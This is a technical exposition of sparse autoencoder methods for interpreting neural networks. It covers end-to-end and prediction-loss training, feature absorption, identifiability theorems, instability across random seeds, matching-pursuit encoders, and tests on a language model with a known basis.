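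## Does the prediction loss change which features are learned?

The hand-worked gradient step showed that a prediction loss can tilt a single atom in either direction. Experiments on language models suggest that it can also change much of a dictionary, and that the new dictionary accounts for more of the network's output with fewer active atoms. There is weaker evidence that these atoms are easier to interpret, and some evidence suggests they are harder to interpret.

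### Variance and importance

Suppose a layer's state has two coordinates. The first is always 10 or −10, the second is always 1 or −1, and the later layers use only the second. If the dictionary has room for only one direction, keeping the first coordinate leaves a squared error of 1 on every input, while keeping the second leaves an error of 100. Training on reconstruction therefore keeps the first coordinate, even though it has no effect on the output, while training on the output keeps the second. Real dictionaries have room for many directions, but the sparsity penalty limits how many each code can use.

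In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary SAEs are prone to this mistake. They call a feature functionally important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains such features. Enlarging the dictionary may not help, because several narrow atoms can replace one general atom, which is called feature splitting. In the limit, every input could have its own atom, and the dictionary would reconstruct activations very well without explaining the network's behaviour.

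An SAE can also leave out a weak but important feature, like the faint blue in the colour example. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) try to correct for this in the encoder. When selecting the K entries to keep, their version of TopK also uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to the activations. At equal sparsity, the rebuilt activations preserved the network's performance better, and the entries steered its output more effectively on average.

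Training on the output has its own drawbacks. A dictionary for telling cats from dogs may have no entry for the sofa, so the code can't be used later to check whether the sofa matters in new photographs. The loss also doesn't favor separate entries for two factors with the same effect. If complaints about the acting and complaints about the script each lower a film's predicted rating by one star, a single entry for both predicts the rating as well as two entries would, but a person reading that entry would find the two kinds of complaint mixed together.

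The loss depends only on the network's final output. Braun and colleagues warn that an atom might produce the right output in an unusual way, for instance by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for something else. The dictionary would then describe a computation that the original network doesn't perform.

### Three losses on one frozen network

To separate these effects, Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with three different losses on the same network, GPT-2 small. Let $a$ be the network's activation at layer $l$, $z$ its sparse code, and $\hat a$ the activation that the SAE rebuilds from the code. Let $y$ be the network's original probabilities for the next token, and $\hat y$ its probabilities when $\hat a$ replaces $a$. The three losses are

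$$L_{\text{local}}=\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\phi\|z\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\|z\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\|z\|_1+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

The local loss is the ordinary SAE loss. The end-to-end loss replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. The last loss adds the reconstruction error at the layers after the SAE ("ds" stands for downstream). Here $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations of layer $k$ without and with the SAE in place. This loss has no reconstruction term at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still discard anything that the later layers don't use.

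Only the SAEs were trained, while GPT-2 small stayed frozen. The network, the text and the SAE architecture were the same for each loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. This was not full joint training, because the later layers could not adapt to the sparse code and the target was the network's own output instead of a correct answer.

Each SAE took its input from the residual stream, a running state of 768 numbers per token that each layer uses and adds to. Each dictionary started with 46,080 entries, and each SAE trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens of web text. To evaluate an SAE, Braun and colleagues replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the network's cross-entropy loss rose above its usual 3.139. An entry counts as live if its coefficient is nonzero at least once over 500,000 tokens. The table compares SAEs that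 raised the loss by similar amounts at each layer.

| Layer | Loss used to train the SAE | L0 | Live entries | Increase in network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41k | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22k | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.2 | 18k | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26k | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22k | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15k | 0.125 |
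| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33k | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25k | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end + downstream | 70.2 | 25k | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the local SAE needs 69 active entries per token to match the end-to-end SAE, which needs 27. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, SAEs trained with either new loss raised the network's loss by less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. They took a little over 11 hours to train at layer 6, compared with under five for local SAEs. The extra computing doesn't explain the gap, since neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training text noticeably improved the local SAEs.

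Braun and colleagues found that the local SAE at layer 10 used some of its capacity on atoms that all pointed away from the direction in which the activations vary most. On a map that places similar atoms close together, the region containing these atoms held 593 from the local SAE and only two from the SAE with the downstream loss. Activations have very large values along that direction at the first token of a passage and smaller outliers at the markers between texts. At other positions, the exact value has little effect on the output. Replacing it there with values from other passages changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any other of the 30 directions of greatest variance.

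The local SAE reconstructed this direction accurately at every token. The SAE with the downstream loss reconstructed it almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 with the original) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). This result resembles the two-coordinate example above, but in a real network, and is probably the clearest evidence that reconstruction training uses atoms on variation that the output doesn't depend on.

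### The same output by a different route

The pure end-to-end SAE has the lowest L0 at each layer in the table, but Braun and colleagues were right to warn that it might rely on unusual computations in later layers. It moved the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than the local SAE did, although the outputs were about equally good.

Scale explains only part of this difference. At layer 6, excluding the first token, the activations that the end-to-end SAE rebuilt were on average 31% as long as the originals, compared with 92% for the local SAE and 56% for the one with the downstream loss. GPT-2 rescales its residual stream before each layer uses it, so a shrunken activation can still produce a similar output, and smaller entries also reduce the L1 penalty. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs did much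 better, but the overall pattern remained.

Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds reached similar L0 and loss but learned quite different atoms. Apparently many dictionaries can reproduce the network's output, and training finds one of them more or less by accident. This is a serious problem for inspection, because someone who named every entry in one dictionary would have learned about only that training run. A second run could yield a different list of names that accounts for the output just as well.

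Adding the downstream reconstruction loss mostly fixed this. Errors in the later layers were nearly the same as the local SAE's, and two runs with different seeds learned similar atoms, as did two local runs in this experiment. Other studies have found that ordinary SAEs can also learn different features from different seeds. The added loss raised L0 at layer 6 from 27.5 to 36.8, still about half the local SAE's. It serves much the same purpose as the reconstruction term that Mairal and colleagues mixed into their supervised objective, but applies to later layers instead of the input.

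The atoms did change, and most of those in the pure end-to-end dictionary had no very close match in the local dictionary. With the downstream loss, the atoms fell into two groups, one with near matches in the local dictionary and one that pointed in very different directions.

### Are the new entries easier to read?

The average cosine similarity between an atom and its nearest neighbour was lower with both new losses than in the local dictionary, by 0.04 with the downstream loss and by 0.166 with the pure end-to-end loss. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign of less feature splitting, since split features tend to point in similar directions.

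Some examples fit that reading. The SAE with the downstream loss had entries that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local SAE had separate entries for "led by", "stop by", "directed by", "killed by" and other narrow uses. There were exceptions. For the markers between texts, for example, the downstream SAE had many more distinct entries than the local one. Braun and colleagues chose these groups from places on the map where the two dictionaries differed, so the examples don't measure how common such differences are.

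It isn't obvious which kind of entry is better for a reader. "By" is a simple label for an entry, and a dictionary with fewer entries is quicker to go through. But a name usually follows "directed by" and rarely follows "stop by", so the network's prediction must depend on the difference between these phrases. If the "by" entry doesn't record that difference, the information has to come from other active entries or other tokens, and someone who read only the "by" entry would miss part of the reason for the prediction.

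For a broader test, Braun and colleagues used automated scores, with GPT-4 Turbo describing the entries and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicting their values from the descriptions. They scored about 200 entries per SAE and compared the downstream version with the local one:

| Basis for matching the two SAEs | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar L0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Similar increase in the network's loss | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

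Positive numbers mean the downstream version scored higher. Only the differences of 0.08 and 0.10 were statistically significant. In those two comparisons the local SAE had about twice as many active entries, and the advantage disappeared when the number of active entries (L0) was similar. So the improvement seems to come from sparsity. The prediction loss helps indirectly, by letting the SAE use fewer entries for the same performance.

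Braun and colleagues say their method does not reduce interpretability. The scores support this only for the downstream version, because the comparison left out the pure end-to-end SAE, whose atoms changed with the seed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also gives a general reason to be careful with such scores.

### How much of the gain needs new atoms?

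A lower loss with the SAE in place doesn't by itself show that the SAE has learned different features. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction alone, then added KL divergence to the loss for only the last 25 million tokens. Unlike either of Braun and colleagues' new losses, the combined loss keeps the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. The short second stage closed 20–50% of the gap between the network's loss with the SAE and its loss without it.

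On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, the short stage matched or beat using the combined loss from the start when 40, 80 or 160 entries were active, but did worse with 20. Karvonen also found that a rank-2 change to a finished SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement from retraining all of them. Much of the error in a reconstruction-trained SAE therefore seems easy to correct without learning a new dictionary. The gap may also have been unusually large in Braun and colleagues' experiment, because they used ReLU encoders with an L1 penalty. Karvonen suggests that an output loss helps such SAEs more, since the penalty makes their entries too small.

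Using the combined loss from the start did have an effect on the features. Karvonen tested the SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes:

- targeted probe perturbation, which removes the entries for one concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse while classifiers for other concepts don't;
- spurious correlation removal, which tries to remove a misleading cue from a classifier by setting entries to zero;
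- RAVEL, which checks whether editing entries can change one fact about a thing, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

SAEs trained with the combined loss throughout scored notably lower on all three tests than SAEs trained on reconstruction, despite similar cross-entropy. They also showed more absorption, in which a general entry stays at zero on inputs where a more specific one is active. The short second stage raised RAVEL scores and lowered spurious correlation removal scores for ReLU SAEs, and tended to do the reverse for TopK SAEs.

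Karvonen offers two possible explanations for the low scores. The first is that training through the rest of the network requires whole passages in order, so the SAE receives runs of related tokens instead of a shuffled mixture. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference, which is some evidence against this explanation, but Karvonen tried it only in the short second stage. The second explanation is that the network's own computations don't divide neatly into human concepts. If so, the prediction loss would make the code more faithful to the network but harder to read, and the code would score worse on tests built around human concepts. These benchmarks can't distinguish this from a code that is simply worse.

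A designer can also hold the SAE fixed and adapt the network to it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) do this in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* by adding small trainable terms to the network's weights. Karvonen got slightly better results by adjusting the SAE instead, and warns that if the encoder doesn't fix the number of active entries and the layers before the SAE can change, training can lower the loss by making more entries active. Tirer and Giryes saw the same rise in active entries when they trained a network and a dictionary together.

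### Adding a classification loss

In all these experiments the target is the network's full output distribution. A classification loss is narrower and should shape the dictionary more strongly. Few studies seem to have trained an SAE with such a loss and compared its readability with a post hoc dictionary's, and the two closest both leave the underlying network frozen. Another approach is to specify what the entries should mean and supervise them directly, without a prediction task. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that SAEs with an extra loss that ties entries to known concepts, such as the subject of a sentence being "actor", track those concepts well.

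In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) started with language models that already classified text, for example by news topic or by whether a film review was positive. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains a TopK SAE on the model's internal state for each sentence. At the same time, it trains a small classifier to reproduce the model's label from a subset of the SAE's entries. It uses the remaining entries only for reconstruction and discards them afterwards. It also penalizes any entry that is active on more than 10% of the sentences in a batch.

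Le Bail and colleagues compared this with a plain TopK SAE on seven models and four datasets, extracting 20 concepts each time. They measured an entry's effect by setting it to zero on the sentences where it was active and counting how often the model's label changed. They measured coherence by using a separate language model to compare the sentences that activated the same entry, assuming that sentences with a common concept should be similar. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

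| Model | Labels changed, plain SAE | Labels changed, ClassifSAE | Coherence, plain SAE | Coherence, ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110M) | 2.0% | 9.9% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (304M) | 3.4% | 14.0% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Pythia (410M) | 2.0% | 14.5% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Pythia (1B) | 4.3% | 14.9% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 9.0% | 12.0% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 11.6% | 11.3% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
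| Llama-Instruct (8B) | 16.0% | 17.6% | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Coherence rose for every model, but the entries' effect on labels rose sharply for the small models and hardly at all for the two largest. When Le Bail and colleagues added the two new losses separately, the classifier increased the entries' effect on the output, and the penalty on frequently active entries increased coherence. Braun and colleagues' scores also suggested that the gain in readability came from sparsity.

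The coherence measure also favours narrow entries. On Llama-Instruct, an entry was active on average on 42% of sentences in the plain SAE and 10% in ClassifSAE. A group containing 42% of a dataset's sentences can hardly be very uniform, so some of the rise in coherence may come only from entries being active on fewer sentences. Human readers didn't score the entries.

HI-Concept, another method in the same comparison, optimises the effect on the model's output more directly. On BERT, removing a HI-Concept concept changed the label 30% of the time, three times as often as with ClassifSAE, but the concepts' coherence was only 0.18. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that no current method fully reconciles influence on the output with interpretability.

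In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on the activations of CLIP, a vision model, for photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their SAE also learns a table of how strongly each entry is associated with each class. An image's score for a class is the average association between that class and the image's active entries, and the loss is lower when the correct class scores higher relative to the others. The main version uses a smooth approximation of TopK so that the gradient includes the effect of changing which entries are active, which ordinary backpropagation through TopK leaves out.

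With about 380 active entries per image, this SAE reconstructed 93.4% of the variance in the activations, compared with 97.3% for an ordinary SAE of the same type. When Stępień and colleagues shuffled the class labels at random, it reconstructed 97.7%. The loss in reconstruction therefore came from learning the classes, not from the added components themselves. The learned table also agreed well with associations measured on new images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with at best 0.56 for ordinary SAEs with tables computed after training.

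The labels helped less with classification. The class with the highest score was correct for 75% to 80% of images, depending on the version, compared with 76% for an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty and a table computed afterwards.

Stępień and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, the class table, classification and editing, but apart from showing some example heatmaps, they did not test whether people could understand individual entries. Their editing results are not encouraging on that point. On targeted probe perturbation, the main version scored 0.08 when 20 entries per class were removed, and the ordinary SAE of the same type scored 0.45. With 600 entries removed, the scores were 0.51 and 0.05. The classification loss allowed a class to be removed more cleanly, but it also spread each class over hundreds of entries, so a person would have to read a great many of them to learn why the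 system classified a photograph as a Siamese cat.

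## When does sparsity recover the factors behind the data?

Each entry of a sparse code tracks a factor of the data, such as "is a dog", only if the data allow a single good sparse description and training finds it. A sparsity penalty doesn't ensure this, because it makes codes sparse whatever the atoms are. Theorems give conditions under which a sparse code, or a whole dictionary, is unique. The activations of language models probably violate some of these conditions, and experiments with known factors show what kinds of errors result.

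### Uniqueness with a known dictionary

Suppose someone already has the correct atoms, and an input is an exact weighted sum of k of them. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally Sparse Representation in General (Nonorthogonal) Dictionaries*, proved that no other code with k or fewer non-zero entries rebuilds this input, provided that

$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\Big)$$

where μ is the coherence of the dictionary. With a coherence of 0.06 the right-hand side is 8.8, so the theorem covers codes with up to eight non-zero entries.

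The proof is short. If two different codes with at most k non-zero entries rebuild the same input, their difference h has at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfies Dh = 0. Take the largest entry of h in absolute value, $h_i$, and multiply Dh = 0 by the matching atom. This gives

$$h_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}\langle d_i,d_j\rangle\,h_j$$

The sum has at most 2k − 1 non-zero terms, none larger than $\mu|h_i|$, so $|h_i|\le\mu(2k-1)|h_i|$. This requires μ(2k − 1) to be at least 1, so k must be at least (1 + 1/μ)/2. For smaller k, two such codes can't exist.

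The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three colour atoms have a coherence of 0.5, so the theorem covers only one colour at a time. Red and green light, both at strength 2, give the same state as blue at strength −2, which is a sparser code. If weights can't be negative, the blue code is ruled out, and (2, 2, 0) is again the only code with at most two non-zero entries.

Dictionaries for language models are usually far outside the theorem's range. A typical SAE in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) has 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active entries. The theorem would cover 40 entries only if the coherence were below 0.013. By the Welch bound, a standard limit on how close to orthogonal a large set of directions can be, the coherence of such a dictionary is at least 0.033, so the theorem covers at most 15 entries. The codes may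 still be unambiguous, because coherence depends on the single worst pair of atoms, and most inputs may not use that pair.

### When the dictionary is learned too

Learning the dictionary makes the solution ambiguous in more ways. Reordering the atoms is harmless, as is flipping the signs of both an atom and its entry. A model is identifiable if its solutions differ only in these ways.

Sparse codes can reveal factors only if the factors are sparse and occur in varied combinations. Suppose two factors each have their own direction in a plane. If most inputs contain only one of them, the data lie mostly along two lines. Atoms along those lines give most inputs a single active entry, while any other pair of atoms would usually need two. If both factors are always present in varying amounts, the data fill the plane. Every pair of atoms then needs two entries for nearly every input, so comparing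 L0 can't identify the true pair.

Nelson and colleagues call SAEs identifiable if two of them, trained separately on unlimited data, would have nearly the same atoms and produce nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. If two runs give different lists of factors, at least one list is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that the atoms match real factors, because both runs can be wrong in the same way.

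Their main theorem gives conditions for such agreement. Both SAEs must rebuild nearly every input closely, and atoms that are active on the same input, or on either of two inputs, must be close to orthogonal as a group. More precisely, for some small δ, any code z that uses only those atoms must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

This is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property from signal processing, which requires the same of every possible group of atoms. Checking only the groups that occur is much easier. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well using different active entries.

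The theorem also requires that, for every atom, some pairs of inputs have codes that share that atom and no other. This fails if one atom is active only when another is. For example, any two pictures of labradors are also pictures of dogs, so "labrador" can never be the only atom their codes share. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such hierarchies, which are common in language.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), occurring one at a time, and the atoms are (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A ReLU encoder with the atoms as its weights gives the first feature the code (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the second (0.71, 0, 0.71). Both codes reconstruct their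 inputs exactly, but no atom points along either feature. However, each code has two nonzero entries, while a dictionary of the true features would need only one, so a strict enough limit on L0 would rule out these atoms.

Training can also stop at a bad solution that isn't even optimal. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features. One entry has the value 1 for both features and rebuilds each as (0.5, 0.5), while a second entry is never active. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error, and the inactive entry has no gradient that could activate it. They call this a spurious partial minimum and prove that similar ones exist for a wide range of patterns in which one entry responds to several features. The proof uses an approximate loss in which features occur separately. It also doesn't rule out improvements from changing the encoder and decoder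 together, so training might get stuck at these points but won't necessarily. Restarting inactive entries during training lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, which fits this account.

Tang and colleagues tested how often training goes wrong, using artificial activations generated from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with each feature active at most 1% of the time. They counted a feature as recovered if some encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. A TopK SAE with 16,000 entries recovered 84.9% of the features, so it mostly avoided the bad solutions that the theory allows. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty recovered none. Its average best match was 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. Poor tuning of the penalty may partly explain such a large gap between the two SAEs.

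The proposed repair, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that ties some entries to known directions. Anchoring raised recovery of the unanchored features to 87.6% for the TopK SAE, and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active entries vary between inputs. The improvement is small, and the method needs some correct directions to start with.

### Absorption

Hierarchies among factors can prevent sparsity from recovering them, even with a perfect encoder and optimiser. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors for "dog" and "labrador". The input is p + c for a labrador and p for any other dog, but never c alone. The table compares a dictionary with atoms p and c to one with atoms p and (p + c)/√2.

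| Input | Code with p and c | L0 | L1 | Code with p and (p + c)/√2 | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog (p) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador (p + c) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the second has lower L0 and L1, so training with either penalty favours a dictionary whose "dog" entry is zero on labradors. This is called absorption. The entry still looks correct to anyone who reads the inputs on which it is largest, because those are all dogs. The gaps show up only if someone checks dogs on which the entry is zero.

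An ordinary SAE encoder can produce this code in one step, using the direction p − c for the first entry and √2·c for the second. The first entry is then 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors.

Adding a prediction loss doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the task is to detect whether a picture contains a dog. With separate atoms, a linear predictor puts a weight of 1 on "dog" and 0 on "labrador". With the absorbed dictionary, it puts 1 on the first entry and 0.71 on the second, and gives the same answers. The same holds for any task that a linear predictor can solve from the original activations, because both dictionaries preserve them. The prediction loss is therefore equal for both dictionaries, so the sparsity penalty determines which one training favors.

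Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term "absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They studied entries that seem to detect a word's first letter. An entry for words starting with S might be active on most such words but inactive on "short", because a more specific entry for "short" already includes the first-letter direction. They tested hundreds of SAEs for language models and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity isn't enough to solve the problem.

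*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives more general conditions that every optimum of the L1 objective with non-negative codes must satisfy, without assuming that true factors exist. For two entries A and B, take the values of B on all inputs where A is zero, subtract B's overall average, and divide by the difference between that average and B's lowest value. The range of the results must contain minus the cosine similarity of the two atoms. If B is active only when A is, every result is −1, so the cosine similarity would have to be 1 and the two atoms would be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" in their ordinary senses. It can contain "labrador" and "dog of any other breed", which is absorption, or a separate entry for each breed.

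Factors that occur independently, or that exclude each other, pass Dorrell's test much more easily. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, he found no violations of the condition among 14 million pairs of entries on the kind of web text used for training. He did find violations, mostly in parent–child pairs, when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code. In French text, for example, an entry for French loanwords was active so widely that it was on whenever a certain grammatical entry was. So a name that fits an entry on the training text may not fit it on other text. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Dorrell derived them for the L1 objective with an ideal encoder, so they don't automatically apply to TopK SAEs.

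### Larger dictionaries and different seeds

As the dictionary grows, broad atoms tend to split. Dorrell recounts an early case in which a small SAE had one atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had separate atoms for its digits, letters and ASCII characters. Splitting can continue until every input has its own atom. This is because if an input activates two atoms that point in different directions, a new atom pointing at that input rebuilds it with a lower L1 norm, as the combined labrador atom did.

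Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no single dictionary size is obviously the right one. When they added entries from a large SAE to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But the large dictionary's entries weren't indivisible, because another SAE, trained on these entries as data, could often rebuild one from a few more general entries. For example, an entry for Einstein broke down into directions for "scientist", "famous person" and a link with Germany.

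Levinson's *MetaSAEs* (2026) turns this diagnosis into a training penalty. He trains the two SAEs together and penalises the first when the second can easily rebuild its entries. ("Joint training" in his title refers to these two dictionaries, and no task is involved.) On GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced the average correlation between entries by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248. In one case, a single entry for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too". However, the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, only 51.6% of matched entries scored higher than before, and the strongest setting of the penalty made entries more correlated, so this is at best a partial fix. It is also unclear whether the Einstein entry should be split, since for some purposes a reader wants a single entry for a person.

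Even with the size fixed, the features an SAE learns depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did, even at the same sparsity.

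Nelson and colleagues tried three changes aimed at the conditions in their theorem. They allowed entries to be negative, so the dictionary doesn't need two opposite atoms for one direction. They then added a penalty on overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. The table shows how well pairs of SAEs with different seeds agreed. Atom similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, and entry overlap is the number of entries active in both codes divided by the number active in either. The artificial data came from 4,096 random atoms, and the real data from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

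| SAE | Atom similarity, artificial | Entry overlap, artificial | Atom similarity, Pythia | Entry overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative entries | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the full set of changes made training almost perfectly repeatable with 40 active entries per input, far more than the coherence theorem covers. Plain TopK was at a disadvantage there because the artificial factors could be negative. On Pythia, the full set of changes was slightly less stable than plain TopK. Allowing negative entries helped most, but more than a third of the entries active in either code were still not shared. As the theory predicts, the atoms could be fairly similar while the codes differed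 a good deal, so anyone who compares only the dictionaries of two runs will overestimate how much the runs agree in explaining a given input.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, suggest a different cause, that the encoder direction that activates an entry can diverge from the entry's atom. They found that the two are nearly orthogonal in a substantial fraction of entries. Their method fixes the inner product of the two directions at 1 for every entry. With this constraint, the atoms varied less between seeds and almost every entry was active at least some of the time, whereas about 20% of entries are never active in ordinary ReLU SAEs with some 4,000 entries. They also dispute the stability reported for archetypal SAEs, which restrict atoms to mixtures of data points, arguing that it arises because different runs start from the same clusters.

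But this constraint can't prevent absorption. The absorbed dictionary in the labrador example satisfies it exactly, because the inner product of p − c with p is 1, and so is that of √2·c with (p + c)/√2. Runs with different seeds could all learn the same "dog" entry with the same gap.

### What a single encoding step misses

The discussion of absorption has so far assumed an encoder that finds the best code for each input. The colour example showed that a one-step encoder can give the wrong weights when atoms overlap. Such an encoder can also choose the wrong atoms. Suppose the atoms are a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and d = (0, 0, 1), and the input is 2a + d, or (2, 0, 1). The inner products of the input with a, b and d are 2, 1.6 and 1. An encoder that keeps the two atoms with the largest inner products therefore chooses a and b, including b only because it overlaps with a, and misses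 d.

Matching pursuit, a much older algorithm from signal processing, avoids this error by choosing atoms one at a time:

1. Compute the inner product of every atom with the residual, which at the start is the whole input.
2. Choose the atom with the largest inner product and use that number as its entry.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual, and repeat.

In the example, it first chooses a, with a weight of 2. The residual is then (0, 0, 1), whose inner products with the atoms are 0, 0 and 1. It therefore chooses d next, with a weight of 1, and the code is correct. An SAE encoder can learn weights that differ from the atoms, which would be enough to separate three atoms in three dimensions. But when there are more atoms than dimensions, no linear step can cancel all the overlaps.

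Matching pursuit also makes mistakes. For the input a + b, it may first choose a, with weight 1.8, and then b, with weight 0.36, when both weights should be 1. A refinement called orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the weights after each choice and finds the correct weights in this case.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps, and compared it with one-step SAEs on the MNIST digits. It reconstructed the digits more accurately at every sparsity level they tried, with about half as many parameters. Its dictionary was more coherent than the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms it chose for any one digit overlapped less. Early steps tended to choose atoms that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes. This looks like a hierarchy of factors, but it can't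 be checked because nobody knows the true factors of handwriting.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by the same group, tested SAEs on data with known factors. The data came from a tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Parent and child directions were orthogonal, while siblings could overlap. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, with the children's atoms tilted towards their parents. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries nested inside a large one so that general concepts keep their own entries. They preserved the hierarchy but pushed siblings apart, so that siblings had negative similarities absent from the true directions. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities between siblings when the siblings' overlap was low to moderate, but got both wrong when it was high.

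The result is encouraging, but the data suited the method because, after removing each atom, matching pursuit searches for something orthogonal to it. The encoder also doesn't remove the incentive to absorb. In the labrador example, two steps reconstruct every input exactly with either dictionary, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favour separate atoms.

To separate the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary, Nelson and colleagues took pairs of dictionaries learned with negative entries allowed and recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit. On the artificial data, the overlap between the active entries of the two codes rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good and the one-step encoder was the weak part. On Pythia, the overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.398. The five-step encoder likewise gave the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia but the least stable codes.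 A better encoder helps if the data are sparse sums of fixed atoms, but on real activations it may just have more ways to rebuild the same input. Some features may also not be single directions.

### A language model with a known basis

Artificial activations are easy to check but may not resemble those of a language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on simple children's stories, designing it so that its computation has the form that SAEs assume. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active for each token. Each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by its activity, so the output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors with non-negative weights. Most of the neurons the researchers examined responded to something easy to describe, such as loud sounds.

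They then trained an SAE on the outputs of the third of these layers, with the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. They also trained a transcoder, which has the same structure but predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. For each true vector they found the most similar learned atom:

| Method | Average cosine similarity to the true output vectors | Normalised reconstruction error |
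|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |

For comparison, 8,192 random directions in the layer's 256 dimensions would average about 0.24. The SAE left less than 4% of the output unexplained on data that exactly matched its assumptions, but its atoms were on average closer to perpendicular than parallel to the true vectors. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own units. The ranking of the two methods stayed the same with four or 16 active entries and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions.

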